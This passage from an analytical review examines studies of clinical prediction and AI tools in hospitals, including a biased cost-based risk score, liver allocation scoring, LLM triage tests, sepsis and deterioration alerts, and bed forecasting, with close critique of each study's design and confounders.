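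In the real records, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. At the cut-off for automatic consideration, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients, which raised the Black share of that group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

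They also trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The company that made the software repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and, with the researchers, tried a label that combined health with cost, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score. In October 2019, New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, and asked it either to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it.

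Doctors could enrol patients whom the score had placed too low, but this corrected only a small part of the disparity, far less than changing the label would have. This is unsurprising, because each doctor saw individual patients with scores and could not see that the whole scale was shifted. An ordinary accuracy check would also have missed the problem, because the score would have passed a test against cost.

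### A five-year horizon for liver transplants

Since 2018 the UK has used a formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, to allocate most livers from brain-dead donors. For each liver, the formula estimates how long a patient would live with that transplant and without it, and the difference is the score. The patient with the highest score normally gets the first offer, and the transplant team can decline it.

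The formula counts only the next five years. A hypothetical comparison, in years of life, shows what this does.

| | With transplant | Without transplant | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30, next 5 years | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Patient aged 65, next 5 years | 4.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Patient aged 30, next 20 years | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| Patient aged 65, next 20 years | 10 | 2 | 8 |

When benefit is measured over five years, the older patient ranks first, mainly because the younger one is more likely to survive for a while without a new liver. The younger patient ranks first when it is measured over 20 years. Most people live for at least five years after a transplant, so a short horizon counts almost none of the decades that young patients could gain.

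*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia et al., 2024) modelled the score across ages and found that it favoured older patients over younger ones with similar disease. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, monitors its results but was still using the five-year horizon in late 2024.

The shorter period can be defended because predictions 20 years ahead are much less certain, and because a long horizon would move many older patients down the list, and some of them would die waiting. The choice is partly statistical and partly a judgement about fairness between ages, so more accurate five-year predictions would not settle it. Someone reading the ranked list on the day an organ becomes available cannot see which period was used.

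### Large language models and emergency records

Researchers have recently tested large language models (LLMs) in similar ways, using emergency staff's notes. An LLM can read a nurse's free text without a developer first turning it into numbers.

In 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues published a study in *Science* that included the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. They compared o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, with two senior physicians at three stages: triage, the emergency doctor's first assessment, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each stage, the model and the physicians read the same text and listed the most likely diagnoses. Other physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. At triage, o1 named the correct diagnosis or something very close in about two-thirds of cases, and the two physicians did so in about half. The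 gap narrowed at later stages, when more information was available.

With 76 patients, the model's figure at triage has a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 percentage points. The physicians also worked from text alone, when in practice they could have looked at the patient and asked questions. But OpenAI has released several generations of models since o1, so the result may understate what current ones can do.

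The study measured diagnosis, but triage requires ranking patients by urgency. If nine of ten patients with chest pain have acid reflux and one is having a heart attack, a system that diagnoses reflux every time is right in 90% of cases but would leave the heart attack patient in the waiting room. A triage nurse who sends all ten for an immediate heart tracing may not have diagnosed anyone, but she has given the dangerous case the right priority.

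In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026), Hang Sheung Wong and Tsz Kwan Wong, two emergency doctors in Hong Kong, tested an LLM directly on urgency. Hong Kong's public hospitals use five triage categories, with target waits of 0, 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes. The test used DeepSeek-V3, whose developer has since released newer models. In one version, the model received only instructions. In the other, which used retrieval-augmented generation, the software first retrieved similar cases from a store of 3,000 other visits and the relevant parts of the official triage guidelines, then gave both to the model with the new patient's notes.

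The test set was 236 visits to one hospital in 2023. Two nurses with more than ten years of emergency experience used the triage notes to assign each patient a category, without seeing the original category or the outcome. A third nurse settled disagreements.

| | LLM with instructions only | LLM with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the nurses' agreed category | 54% | 80% |
| Over-triage | 68 (28.8%) | 30 (12.7%) |
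| Under-triage | 4 (1.7%) | 3 (1.3%) |

The last two rows group the five categories into three (immediate, urgent and non-urgent), so they leave out smaller errors. Without retrieval, the model rarely ranked a patient too low, but it ranked more than a quarter too high. On a crowded night, that would fill the urgent queue with people who could wait, as false positives do to a radiologist's list. Retrieval mostly corrected the over-ranking. The largest gains were in categories 3 and 4, where a one-step error changes the target wait from 30 minutes to two hours or the reverse.

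Agreement with nurses is a limited standard because nurses also misjudge urgency. Wong and Wong therefore checked 226 of the patients against what happened to them later. Of the 130 who turned out to be seriously ill, the retrieval system had given high priority to 124 and the nurses on duty to 117, and the system's specificity was no lower. The difference was seven patients at one hospital, and the comparison was a secondary analysis. The sample also included more patients from the rare, urgent categories than a hospital would see on a normal day.

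The retrieval store may not work as well at another hospital. It held cases from the same hospital, with the same forms and note-taking habits, so another hospital would need its own store and its own test. Wong and Wong cite earlier studies of LLM triage with agreement scores from 0.125 to 0.899, depending on the model and the cases. A score of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

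### When nobody acts on the score

In all the LLM tests, the software read nurses' notes that were already complete, and its answers did not change how long any patient waited. The same limit applies to the Michigan records. The patients an alert could have helped were the 183 whom the first Epic model flagged and whose antibiotics were late, but the records can't show whether a doctor busy with the other 6,788 flagged patients would have responded, or whether earlier antibiotics would have changed their outcomes.

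Once staff respond to alerts, past records become harder to interpret. If an alert leads a nurse to call a doctor and prompt treatment stops an infection from becoming sepsis, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis and the test counts the alert as a false alarm. An alert can also prompt the cultures and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 uses as evidence of infection, which makes the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledged this risk in their 2026 validation, since staff at all four systems could see the alerts. They found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis, which is somewhat reassuring, but they did not set out to measure deaths. To find out whether patients do better with the alerts, researchers need to compare care with and without them, as they have attempted with several sepsis systems in live use.

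## Before-and-after studies of emergency triage and ward warning systems

The simplest way to compare care with and without a tool is to look at the months before and after a hospital installs it. There was little such evidence for emergency triage until recently. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, searched six databases for the years 2014 to 2024 and found only eight studies that applied AI to triage and reported on workload, safety or performance. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, February 2025) covers 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States, in the 180 days before and after each department began using the TriageGO tool.

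### How TriageGO suggests a level

TriageGO uses what a triage nurse already records: age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. From these, a model built for the individual emergency department estimates the patient's risk of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery (an operation within 12 hours of leaving the department) and admission to hospital.

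The software then turns the risks into a level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery passes a set threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission determines whether it recommends level 3, 4 or 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short written explanation based on estimates of how much each piece of information raised or lowered the patient's risk. The nurse then enters a level, which may differ from the recommended one.

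The triage level determines where the patient goes next. Staff assess patients at levels 1 and 2 first. Patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area, where many don't need a bed, while those at level 3 usually wait longest. For example, a 45-year-old man might have chest pain after moving furniture, with normal vital signs and no history of heart disease. A cautious nurse might choose level 3, and he could wait hours for a bed. If the software gives him a low probability of admission and suggests level 4, he may go home sooner and leave the bed to someone else, which is dangerous if he is having a heart attack.

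### What changed at the three departments

Nurses put far more patients in the two least urgent levels after the tool was introduced. The counts below come from *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation that reuses the data. The figures for levels 1 and 2 were calculated by subtraction.

| Level the nurse assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
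| 1–2 (most urgent) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4–5 (least urgent) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

The median length of stay in the department fell from 311 minutes to 292. After adjusting for other differences between the two periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool.

Nurses also became better at spotting critical illness. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press report on the study, they gave high priority to a larger share of the patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care. They also put a smaller share of all patients in levels 1 and 2, so they had not simply become more cautious. Chest pain became more common among low-urgency patients, as in the example above, and shortness of breath became more common among high-urgency patients.

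The researchers also compared nurses with each other. Those who usually agreed with the tool did better than the tool alone, and those who seldom agreed did worse than the tool alone. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that the first group may have been better nurses to begin with, who could tell when the tool was right. The comparison therefore doesn't show that nurses should agree with the tool more often.

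These results can't show how many patients the tool harmed by ranking them too low. After patients left the emergency department, the study tracked only the operations, admissions and hospital deaths used as its outcomes. If the man with chest pain went home and had a heart attack the next day, he would not count as a missed case.

### Winter, the pandemic and extra patients

A confounder is something that differs between the groups being compared and also affects the result. In a before-and-after study, anything else that changed at about the time the hospital introduced the tool can be a confounder.

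The time of year could explain some of the improvement. The first department started on 19 May 2021 and the last on 4 April 2023. With 180 days on each side, the first compared late November to mid-May with mid-May to mid-November, and the last compared October to early April with April to early October, so both compared a winter with a summer. In winter, respiratory infections fill the wards, and emergency patients wait longer for an inpatient bed. The largest improvement in the press report was a fall of more than two hours in the time before high-urgency patients moved to critical care. With a better triage level, a doctor could see a patient sooner, but triage can't free an intensive care bed, so at least some of that fall probably came from the hospital being less busy.

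Visits also rose by 9.6%, excluding people who left before staff decided where they should go. Levin and colleagues describe this as capacity that the faster service created. But if each patient stays 5% less time, the same space has room for only about 5% more patients, and even the full 19-minute fall would make room for only about 6.5% more. These figures are rough because they use the median stay instead of the mean, but they suggest that demand also rose. A rise in demand would be unsurprising at the first department, whose "before" period fell in the pandemic winter of 2020–21, when many Americans with minor problems stayed away from hospitals.

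Extra patients with minor problems would also raise the share of visits at levels 4 and 5, even if nurses ranked people as before. If all 7,840 additional visits in the table belonged in those levels, the share would have risen from 23.9% to 30.4%, more than half of the observed increase. The extra visits can't explain all of it, because the number of patients at level 3 fell by almost 4,500 while total visits rose. Nurses had very probably changed how they ranked patients in the middle, but the effect on waiting is less certain.

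The adjustment for confounders accounted for some of this, but it could only use what was in the records. A concurrent control, meaning a similar department without the tool over the same months, would have been better. The staggered start could have provided one, since the last department worked without TriageGO for nearly two years after the first began using it. The different start dates do make it less likely that a single event, such as a COVID wave, produced the result at all three sites.

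Jeremiah Hinson, who co-wrote the clinical study, and Scott Levin, who led the economic evaluation, work for Danaher Diagnostics and are entitled to royalties from the software. Another Danaher company, Radiometer, sells it. Taylor has reported research funding from a third Danaher company, Beckman Coulter. These ties don't make the figures wrong, but the size of the effect depends on the adjustments the researchers chose, and a team with no stake in the product might have chosen differently.

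### Who gets the alert on a ward

A ward warning system has to get staff to visit patients they weren't planning to see. An early study, *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017), describes two ward areas in a British hospital where monitors began sending abnormal vital signs straight to a rapid response team, whose staff go to deteriorating patients. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs to open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). The system used no machine learning. The study had no concurrent control, so it can't rule out that deaths would have fallen without the alarms, as they are likely to do after an unusually bad year.

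Four later systems use machine-learning or statistical models. Their main studies appeared between 2020 and 2024, and the software and the hospitals have changed since.

| System | What sets off an alert | Who receives it | What that person should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor (Kaiser Permanente, northern California) | High predicted risk of death or an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours | A nurse at a remote centre | Review the record and call the hospital's rapid response nurse, who sees the patient and speaks to the doctor |
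| TREWS (Johns Hopkins) | Signs of sepsis in the record | The doctor or other senior clinician treating the patient | Open an evaluation page, confirm or dismiss the sepsis, and order treatment |
| COMPOSER (University of California San Diego) | High predicted risk of sepsis within the next few hours | The emergency nurse | Record a response, which may be to notify the doctor at once |
| CHARTwatch (St Michael's Hospital, Toronto) | High predicted risk of death or a move to intensive care | Ward doctors and nurses, with a message to the palliative care team | Follow a pathway with closer monitoring and a fresh assessment by a doctor |

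In the Kaiser arrangement, specially trained nurses check each alert before it reaches the ward. This protects ward staff from false alarms but makes the arrangement the most expensive to run. Kaiser set the threshold to produce about one new alert a day for every 35 patients, and about one alert in six was correct.

### When the alert changes who counts as septic

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, evaluated COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. They studied 5,065 septic patients in the 705 days before the alerts began in December 2022 and 1,152 in the 145 days after. From the earlier data, they forecast what mortality would have been without the alerts. In-hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative reduction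 of 17%. More patients also received the full standard set of sepsis treatments.

The forecast accounts for a steady trend better than a plain comparison of averages does. However, alerts prompt cultures and antibiotics, which count as evidence of sepsis, and the forecast can't fully correct for this. If these add patients with mild infections to the septic group, the group's mortality rate falls even if nobody's treatment has improved.

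The San Diego counts are consistent with this, rising from 7.2 septic patients a day before the alerts to 7.9 after, an increase of about 11%. As an illustration, if the extra patients were mild cases of whom 2% died, and 11.2% of the others died, as before, overall mortality would drop to about 10.3%, which would account for nearly half of the reported fall. The increase may instead be seasonal, because the "after" period ran from December to April, when infections are common. The mix of patients also changed because the "before" period included the Delta and first Omicron waves of COVID-19, while the "after" period came later, when people hospitalised for COVID-19 were less likely to die.

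More recent reports from hospitals raise the same difficulty. In 2025 Cleveland Clinic announced it was extending the commercial successor to TREWS across its hospitals, and said the software had identified 46% more sepsis cases at the first site with a tenth of the false alerts. If those figures hold up, the hospital is finding sepsis more efficiently. But many of the additional cases are presumably milder, so a fall in deaths per septic patient would be hard to interpret. Deaths among all admitted patients would be a more reliable measure, because an alert can't easily change who was admitted.

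### Alerts that doctors answered quickly

*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) examined 6,877 septic patients at five hospitals already using TREWS, all of whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. It compared patients by whether a doctor confirmed the alert within three hours, rather than comparing periods before and after the system was introduced. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed in that time (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of about 19%.

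The study compared patients whose alerts got a prompt response with patients whose alerts got a slow response or none, and doctors don't choose at random which alerts to answer promptly. Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so the study did not compare patients with and without the software. News coverage nevertheless often claimed that the software cuts sepsis deaths by nearly a fifth.

An invented example shows how large the resulting bias can be. Of 1,000 septic patients with alerts, 500 have clear signs, such as a high fever and an obvious source of infection, and 10% of them die. The other 500 are vaguely unwell, and 20% of them die. In this example, answering an alert quickly saves nobody. Doctors confirm 80% of the alerts for clear cases within three hours, because they can see at a glance that the patient has sepsis, but only 30% of the alerts for vague cases.

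| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed within three hours |
|---|---|---|
| Clear symptoms | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 100 patients, 10 deaths |
| Vague symptoms | 150 patients, 30 deaths | 350 patients, 70 deaths |
| All | 550 patients, 70 deaths (12.7%) | 450 patients, 80 deaths (17.8%) |

Mortality is five percentage points lower in the promptly answered group, although speed made no difference to any patient's outcome. Comparing clear cases with clear cases and vague cases with vague ones would remove the gap, and statistical adjustment is meant to do this. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were. However, the records are much better on blood pressure than on whether a patient looked obviously septic, whether the doctor was experienced, or whether the doctor had four other emergencies that night. A short-staffed ward may answer alerts late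 and also deliver the rest of its care late.

Early deaths can add to the bias, because a patient who dies an hour after the alert, before a doctor opens it, falls into the slow group unless the researchers exclude such deaths. Doctors may also hurry to the patients who look worst, which would bias the comparison the other way and make quick responses seem less useful than they are.

Even a perfectly adjusted comparison would show only that acting quickly on an alert is better than acting slowly. It would not show whether a hospital should buy the system, because installing it would gain nothing if doctors would have recognised the same patients just as quickly without the alert.

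### Hospitals and wards without alerts

Kaiser's study has the strongest comparison of the four. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, followed 19 hospitals that switched on the Advance Alert Monitor one after another between 2016 and 2019. The researchers could also identify patients who would have set off an alert at hospitals that had not yet switched it on. They compared two groups of hospital stays in which a patient passed the alert threshold: 15,487 in which nurses responded and 28,462 in which nobody was told. After adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower in the group where nurses responded (confidence interval 10% to 22%).

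This design avoids much of what weakens the other studies. The same score picked the patients in both groups, so extra diagnoses could not add mild cases to just one group, and the study counted patients whether or not anyone answered the alert promptly. Because the hospitals started at different times, the two groups partly overlapped in time. The comparison stays were still earlier on average, so a general improvement in care could account for part of the difference if the adjustment missed it. The result reflects the whole programme, including the remote nurses and the rapid response staff, so a hospital that installed only the score should not expect the same reduction.

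In *Clinical evaluation of a machine learning–based early warning system for patient deterioration*, Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared general medical wards in one hospital before and after CHARTwatch alerts began in late 2020. They made the same comparison for a control group of specialist wards in the hospital that had no alerts. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a scoping review of research related to nursing, reports 13,649 admissions to the general medical wards and 8,470 to the specialist wards. It also notes that nurses used the risk information to decide which patients to watch more closely and how to divide patients among themselves.

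A difference-in-differences analysis compares the change in deaths on wards with alerts to the change on wards without them. If deaths fell on both, something other than the alerts probably contributed, and only the additional fall on the wards with alerts is evidence that the system helped.

| | Non-palliative deaths before | Non-palliative deaths after | Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
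|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, with alerts | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) |
| Specialist wards, without alerts | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63 to 1.28) |

The widely repeated claim that CHARTwatch cut unexpected deaths by 26% comes from the first row. In the second row, deaths also fell by 11% on wards without the alerts, although this estimate is very uncertain. Dividing 0.74 by 0.89 gives 0.83, a 17% reduction beyond the change on the other wards. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the confidence interval around 0.83 runs from about 0.52 to 1.32, so the data are compatible with anything from a 48% reduction to a 32% increase. The result is promising, but the hospital was too small to establish whether the alerts reduced deaths.

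The researchers counted only non-palliative deaths, those of patients who had not moved to end-of-life care, which makes sense because an alert isn't meant to prevent an expected death. But CHARTwatch also notified the palliative care team. If those notifications led some dying patients to choose comfort care sooner, their deaths would not have been counted. These patients may well have had better care as a result, but the count would have been lower even though the software had not saved their lives.

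*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used another way to get comparable groups. At Stanford, Epic's deterioration index alerted the nurse and doctor when a patient's score passed a threshold, and the two were then meant to discuss the patient. The study compared patients just above the threshold with those just below it, who were almost as ill but did not set off an alert. Near the threshold, the combined rate of rapid response calls, moves to intensive care and cardiac arrests was about 10 percentage points lower with the alert, with a confidence interval of roughly 1 to 20. This supports Kaiser's finding that alerts with an agreed response can help, with a different score. It is weaker evidence on survival, because staff decide on rapid response calls and moves to intensive care, and a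 doctor already at the bedside because of an alert has less reason to call the rapid response team.

Randomly choosing which wards get the alerts would remove most of these doubts. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes the plan for such a trial, which tests a warning system based on patterns in nurses' notes.

### SHAKED, a system built on language models

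Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel, developed SHAKED for its emergency departments. Unlike the systems above, which produce a score or a level, SHAKED combines several LLMs to suggest diagnoses and treatments while the patient is still in the department. It also warns of patients who may deteriorate although they looked reasonably well at triage. *Rambam developed AI system identifies hidden medical emergencies* describes a young woman whose symptoms strongly suggested a stroke. As staff prepared to start the stroke protocol, SHAKED flagged complicated dental work from two weeks earlier as a possible source of infection. The case shows that an LLM can find a relevant detail in a long record, but not how often it does so or how often it distracts staff with irrelevant ones.

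*A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (ynetnews, July 2026) reported the developers' claim that SHAKED had shortened the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a prospective evaluation, published in *Nature Medicine*, of 1,138 patients over four weeks in two emergency units working side by side, one with SHAKED and one without. The average length of stay was 4.9 hours in both. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with SHAKED, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

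That p-value implies a confidence interval from about 20 minutes shorter to 1 minute longer. The developers' figure of 25 minutes is outside that range, although they may have measured a different part of the consultation over a longer period. Since the two units worked at the same time, winter or a new COVID wave could not have produced the difference between them. The units may still have had different patients or staff.

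Doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour of a shift. If a doctor opened it for 68% of patients at the start of a shift, the figure would be about 36% after four hours and 13% after eight. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which is plausible, but the later hours of a shift may also be busier, and the decline over four weeks could partly reflect fading novelty. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so doctors seem to have been choosing where the tool was worth the effort.

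The study followed DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting the first, small-scale use of AI decision support with real patients. A study at this stage can show whether staff open the tool, whether its advice looks sensible to experts, and whether it causes frequent and obvious harm. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but with a sample this small, the true share of inappropriate outputs could be as high as about 5%. The researchers also found no adverse events. If half of the patients were in the unit with SHAKED, the true rate of harm among them could still be as high as about one in 190, which would be more than one patient a day in a department that sees 300 a day.

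The equal lengths of stay also don't settle whether the tool helps. If doctors opened the tool for half of their patients and it saved 20 minutes each time, the average would fall by only 10 minutes, which is easy to miss in a study of this size. A larger trial could detect such an effect, but the developers would first have to find out why doctors stopped using the tool.

Shahar Shelly, who developed SHAKED, warned in Tal Shahaf's Israeli news report *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans make more mistakes", 2026) that doctors who use the system could gradually lose their ability to think without help. He suggested that the system should leave one step of each decision for the doctor to complete. That might keep doctors thinking, but it would also make more work for doctors, many of whom already stop opening the tool a few hours into a shift.

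## Studies of beds, discharges, operating lists and staffing

Warning scores and triage tools give advice about one patient. The managers who run a hospital's beds, operating theatres and rotas work with totals, such as how many patients will need a bed by this evening. Their software usually makes a prediction for each patient and combines these into a forecast of the total. A rule or an optimiser (a program that searches possible allocations for the one that best meets a set objective) can then turn the forecast into a proposal. Some tools stop at the forecast and leave that step to the manager.

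### From ten patients to a number of beds

In an invented example, ten patients are in the emergency department at 4 p.m., and a model estimates their chances of admission as 90%, 90%, 80%, 60%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The expected number of admissions is the sum of these probabilities, 4.8. If the admissions are independent, the variance is the sum of p × (1 − p), which is 1.62, so the standard deviation is about 1.3. Calculating the probability of every combination of admissions gives a 95% chance that three to seven of the patients will need a bed.

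| Beds the manager holds | Chance of too few | Average number left empty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 29% | 0.6 |
| 6 | 9% | 1.3 |
| 7 | 2% | 2.2 |

The manager still has to choose a row from the forecast. Holding a sixth bed cuts the risk of a shortage from 29% to 9%, but that bed has a 71% chance of staying empty. If the only way to keep it free is to postpone a planned operation, the manager must weigh the delay to that patient against the risk that an emergency patient spends the night on a trolley. The forecast range is too narrow if something affects all ten patients at once, such as a cautious doctor taking over the shift.

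King, Farrington and colleagues built a forecast of this kind at University College London Hospitals (UCLH), described in *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* (2022). Their software also estimates how likely each patient is to move to a ward within the next four or eight hours, and adds the admissions it expects among people who have not yet arrived. If 70% of the 4.8 admissions in the example were expected by midnight, and 1.5 later arrivals were expected to need a bed by then, the forecast would be 4.8 × 0.7 + 1.5, or about 4.9 beds.

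The team tested the forecast on records covering 97 days in the winter of 2019–20. Its 4 p.m. predictions of admissions up to midnight were wrong by 4.0 patients on average. The conventional method, a six-week rolling average minus the day's admissions so far, was wrong by 6.5. On records from the pandemic, the errors were 4.2 and 4.9, so the forecast's advantage fell from 2.5 patients to 0.7.

A rolling average is also easy to beat, because it ignores who is in the department. An experienced bed manager who walks round and asks the nurses would be a harder test. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* cites earlier research in which models often predicted admission better than emergency doctors and nurses did, but a bed manager's estimate of total admissions may be better than a nurse's guess about one patient.

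UCLH's bed planners asked for the forecast and get it by email four times a day. UCLH BRC, the hospital's research centre, says its forecasts now cover up to 24 hours ahead. The 2022 study measured only forecast accuracy, and King and colleagues acknowledged that the benefits are hard to separate from the effects of other changes in a hospital.

### Predicting who will leave

Researchers have also done a great deal of work on predicting when patients will go home and free up beds. Pahlevani, Taghavi and Vanberkel (2024), in *A systematic literature review of predicting patient discharges*, reviewed 101 papers on the subject. A hospital can use such a forecast to decide whether it needs emergency measures. Acosta-Perez, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-Time Discharge Volume Predictions in Multisite Health Care Systems*, give the example of transferring patients with simple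 needs to a neighbouring hospital.

*Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na and Villalobos Carballo, 2023) describes software in daily use at a network of seven US hospitals. Every morning it estimates how likely each inpatient is to leave within 24 or 48 hours, and shows the result to clinical teams with colour-coded alerts. The average stay was 0.67 days shorter after the hospitals adopted it. If the average stay had been five days, the same beds could take about 15% more patients. But a fall after adoption is open to the same doubts as the emergency triage results.

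There is also some reason to doubt that knowing which patients could leave tomorrow gets them home sooner. It helps only if staff can bring something forward, such as the doctor's visit, the prescriptions or the transport. Burden and colleagues (2023) tested earlier doctor's visits, without any AI, in a randomised trial at three academic medical centres. They asked some hospital doctors to start their rounds with patients who were ready to leave, and others to do their rounds as usual. According to Klein's summary in *The Hospitalist*, patients in the first group did not leave significantly earlier or have shorter stays. Some doctors in the comparison group already saw such patients first, which would have hidden part of any benefit. Still, if the order of rounds isn't what delays discharge, a better list of who is ready won't help much either.

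### The Mayo Clinic field trial

Mayo Clinic Arizona's emergency department treats some patients in a seated area instead of in beds. Doctors used to choose these patients case by case. Feizi, Orfanoudaki and colleagues (2023) found in *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments* that 72% of the patients chosen this way later needed a bed. Doctors may have expected this for some of them, because they also used the area to start care for people waiting for a bed.

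A model trained on 49,350 visits from 2018 and 2019 predicted who would need a bed. Its predictions went into a queueing model that penalised two errors, seating a patient who turns out to need a bed and giving a bed to a patient who could have sat. The best threshold depended on how busy the department was. A decision tree on paper simplifies the result. Patients at triage levels 4 and 5 go to the seated area, as do level 3 patients with skin, urinary or eye complaints. When the department is full, anyone in the waiting room is eligible.

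*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Emergency Department Vertical Patient Flow Optimization* (Hodgson, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which ran for 13 weeks from February to April 2024. The department spent about five weeks on the old practice, three on training staff and five on the new rule. The average length of stay fell from 258.7 minutes for 5,522 patients to 248.0 minutes for 5,493. After adjustment the reduction was between 7.5 and 11.9 minutes, depending on the statistical model. The share of patients who came back within 72 hours hardly changed.

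This was a before-and-after study without a concurrent control. The second period came later in the spring and had about 3% fewer patients a day, which can shorten waits noticeably in a busy department. The analysis adjusted for staffing and crowding but not for the month or the day of the week, because the hospital had removed dates to protect patients' privacy.

The number of patients seen in the seated area more than tripled:

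| Triage level | Before | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 (0.3%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| 3, with a skin, urinary or eye complaint | 3 (1.2%) | 21 (8.6%) |
| 3, with any other complaint | 47 (1.6%) | 163 (5.3%) |
| 4 | 139 (18%) | 469 (60%) |
| 5 | 7 (20%) | 19 (83%) |
| All | 200 (3.6%) | 679 (12.4%) |

If the rule caused the whole reduction, each of the 479 additional patients would account for about two hours of saved time. That is possible, since a free bed also shortens the next patient's wait, but it is a lot.

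Of the 479 patients, 342 were at levels 4 and 5, the usual fast-track levels, so doctors could have written that part of the rule without a model. Eighteen had the skin, urinary or eye complaints that the model picked out. Staff may have been reluctant to move level 3 patients, or they may have forgotten the list, because the rule was on paper and the record system did not prompt them.

At the point of care, a nurse follows a short checklist and no software scores the patient, so this is not AI. Feizi does not claim otherwise in INFORMS's *Simple Triage Protocol Cuts ER Wait Times Without Adding Beds or Staff* (2026), a press release for the journal version, where he says "Our goal wasn't to add technology to the emergency department". Machine learning helped the researchers write the checklist, but the trial did not compare it with one written by clinicians alone. A paper checklist is easier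 to oversee because any doctor can read it and say which line is wrong.

INFORMS also cites an estimate that a department with 40,000 patients a year could recover nearly 6,800 bed-hours. Saving 11 minutes per patient would total about 7,300 hours, so the estimate seems to include almost all the time saved as bed time. But patients spend part of their stay in the waiting room, where saving time doesn't free a bed.

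### A free bed on the wrong ward

The Mayo rule applied to a decision that staff in the department could make themselves. A bed manager often has less control. If every bed is full, an accurate forecast gives earlier notice of the shortage but does not end it. An empty bed may also be unsuitable for the patient who needs one, as a maternity bed is for a man with pneumonia. A ward may have beds but too few nurses, and the manager may have no authority to move a nurse from another floor.

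One response is to pool beds, so that any specialty can use any suitable bed in the hospital. In *Designing Governance Boundaries for Hospital Bed Management*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model and simulations to study how far pooling should go. A number, α, sets how much of each ward's capacity goes into the shared pool. If transfers are instant and always suitable, full pooling is at least as good as any other arrangement, because a central manager can do whatever the separate wards would have done and also has other options. In the simulations, it was sometimes better for wards to keep some beds to themselves when several wards were under pressure at once and transfers became unreliable. The researchers did not fit the model to a real hospital, so the results can't be used to decide how many beds a ward should keep.

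This flexibility may harm patients. Wang and colleagues cite research by Song and colleagues that associates placement outside the right specialty with longer remaining stays and a higher risk of readmission. They also report that in NHS hospital command centres, where staff follow patient flow on shared screens, some transfers became faster but patient flow did not improve consistently.

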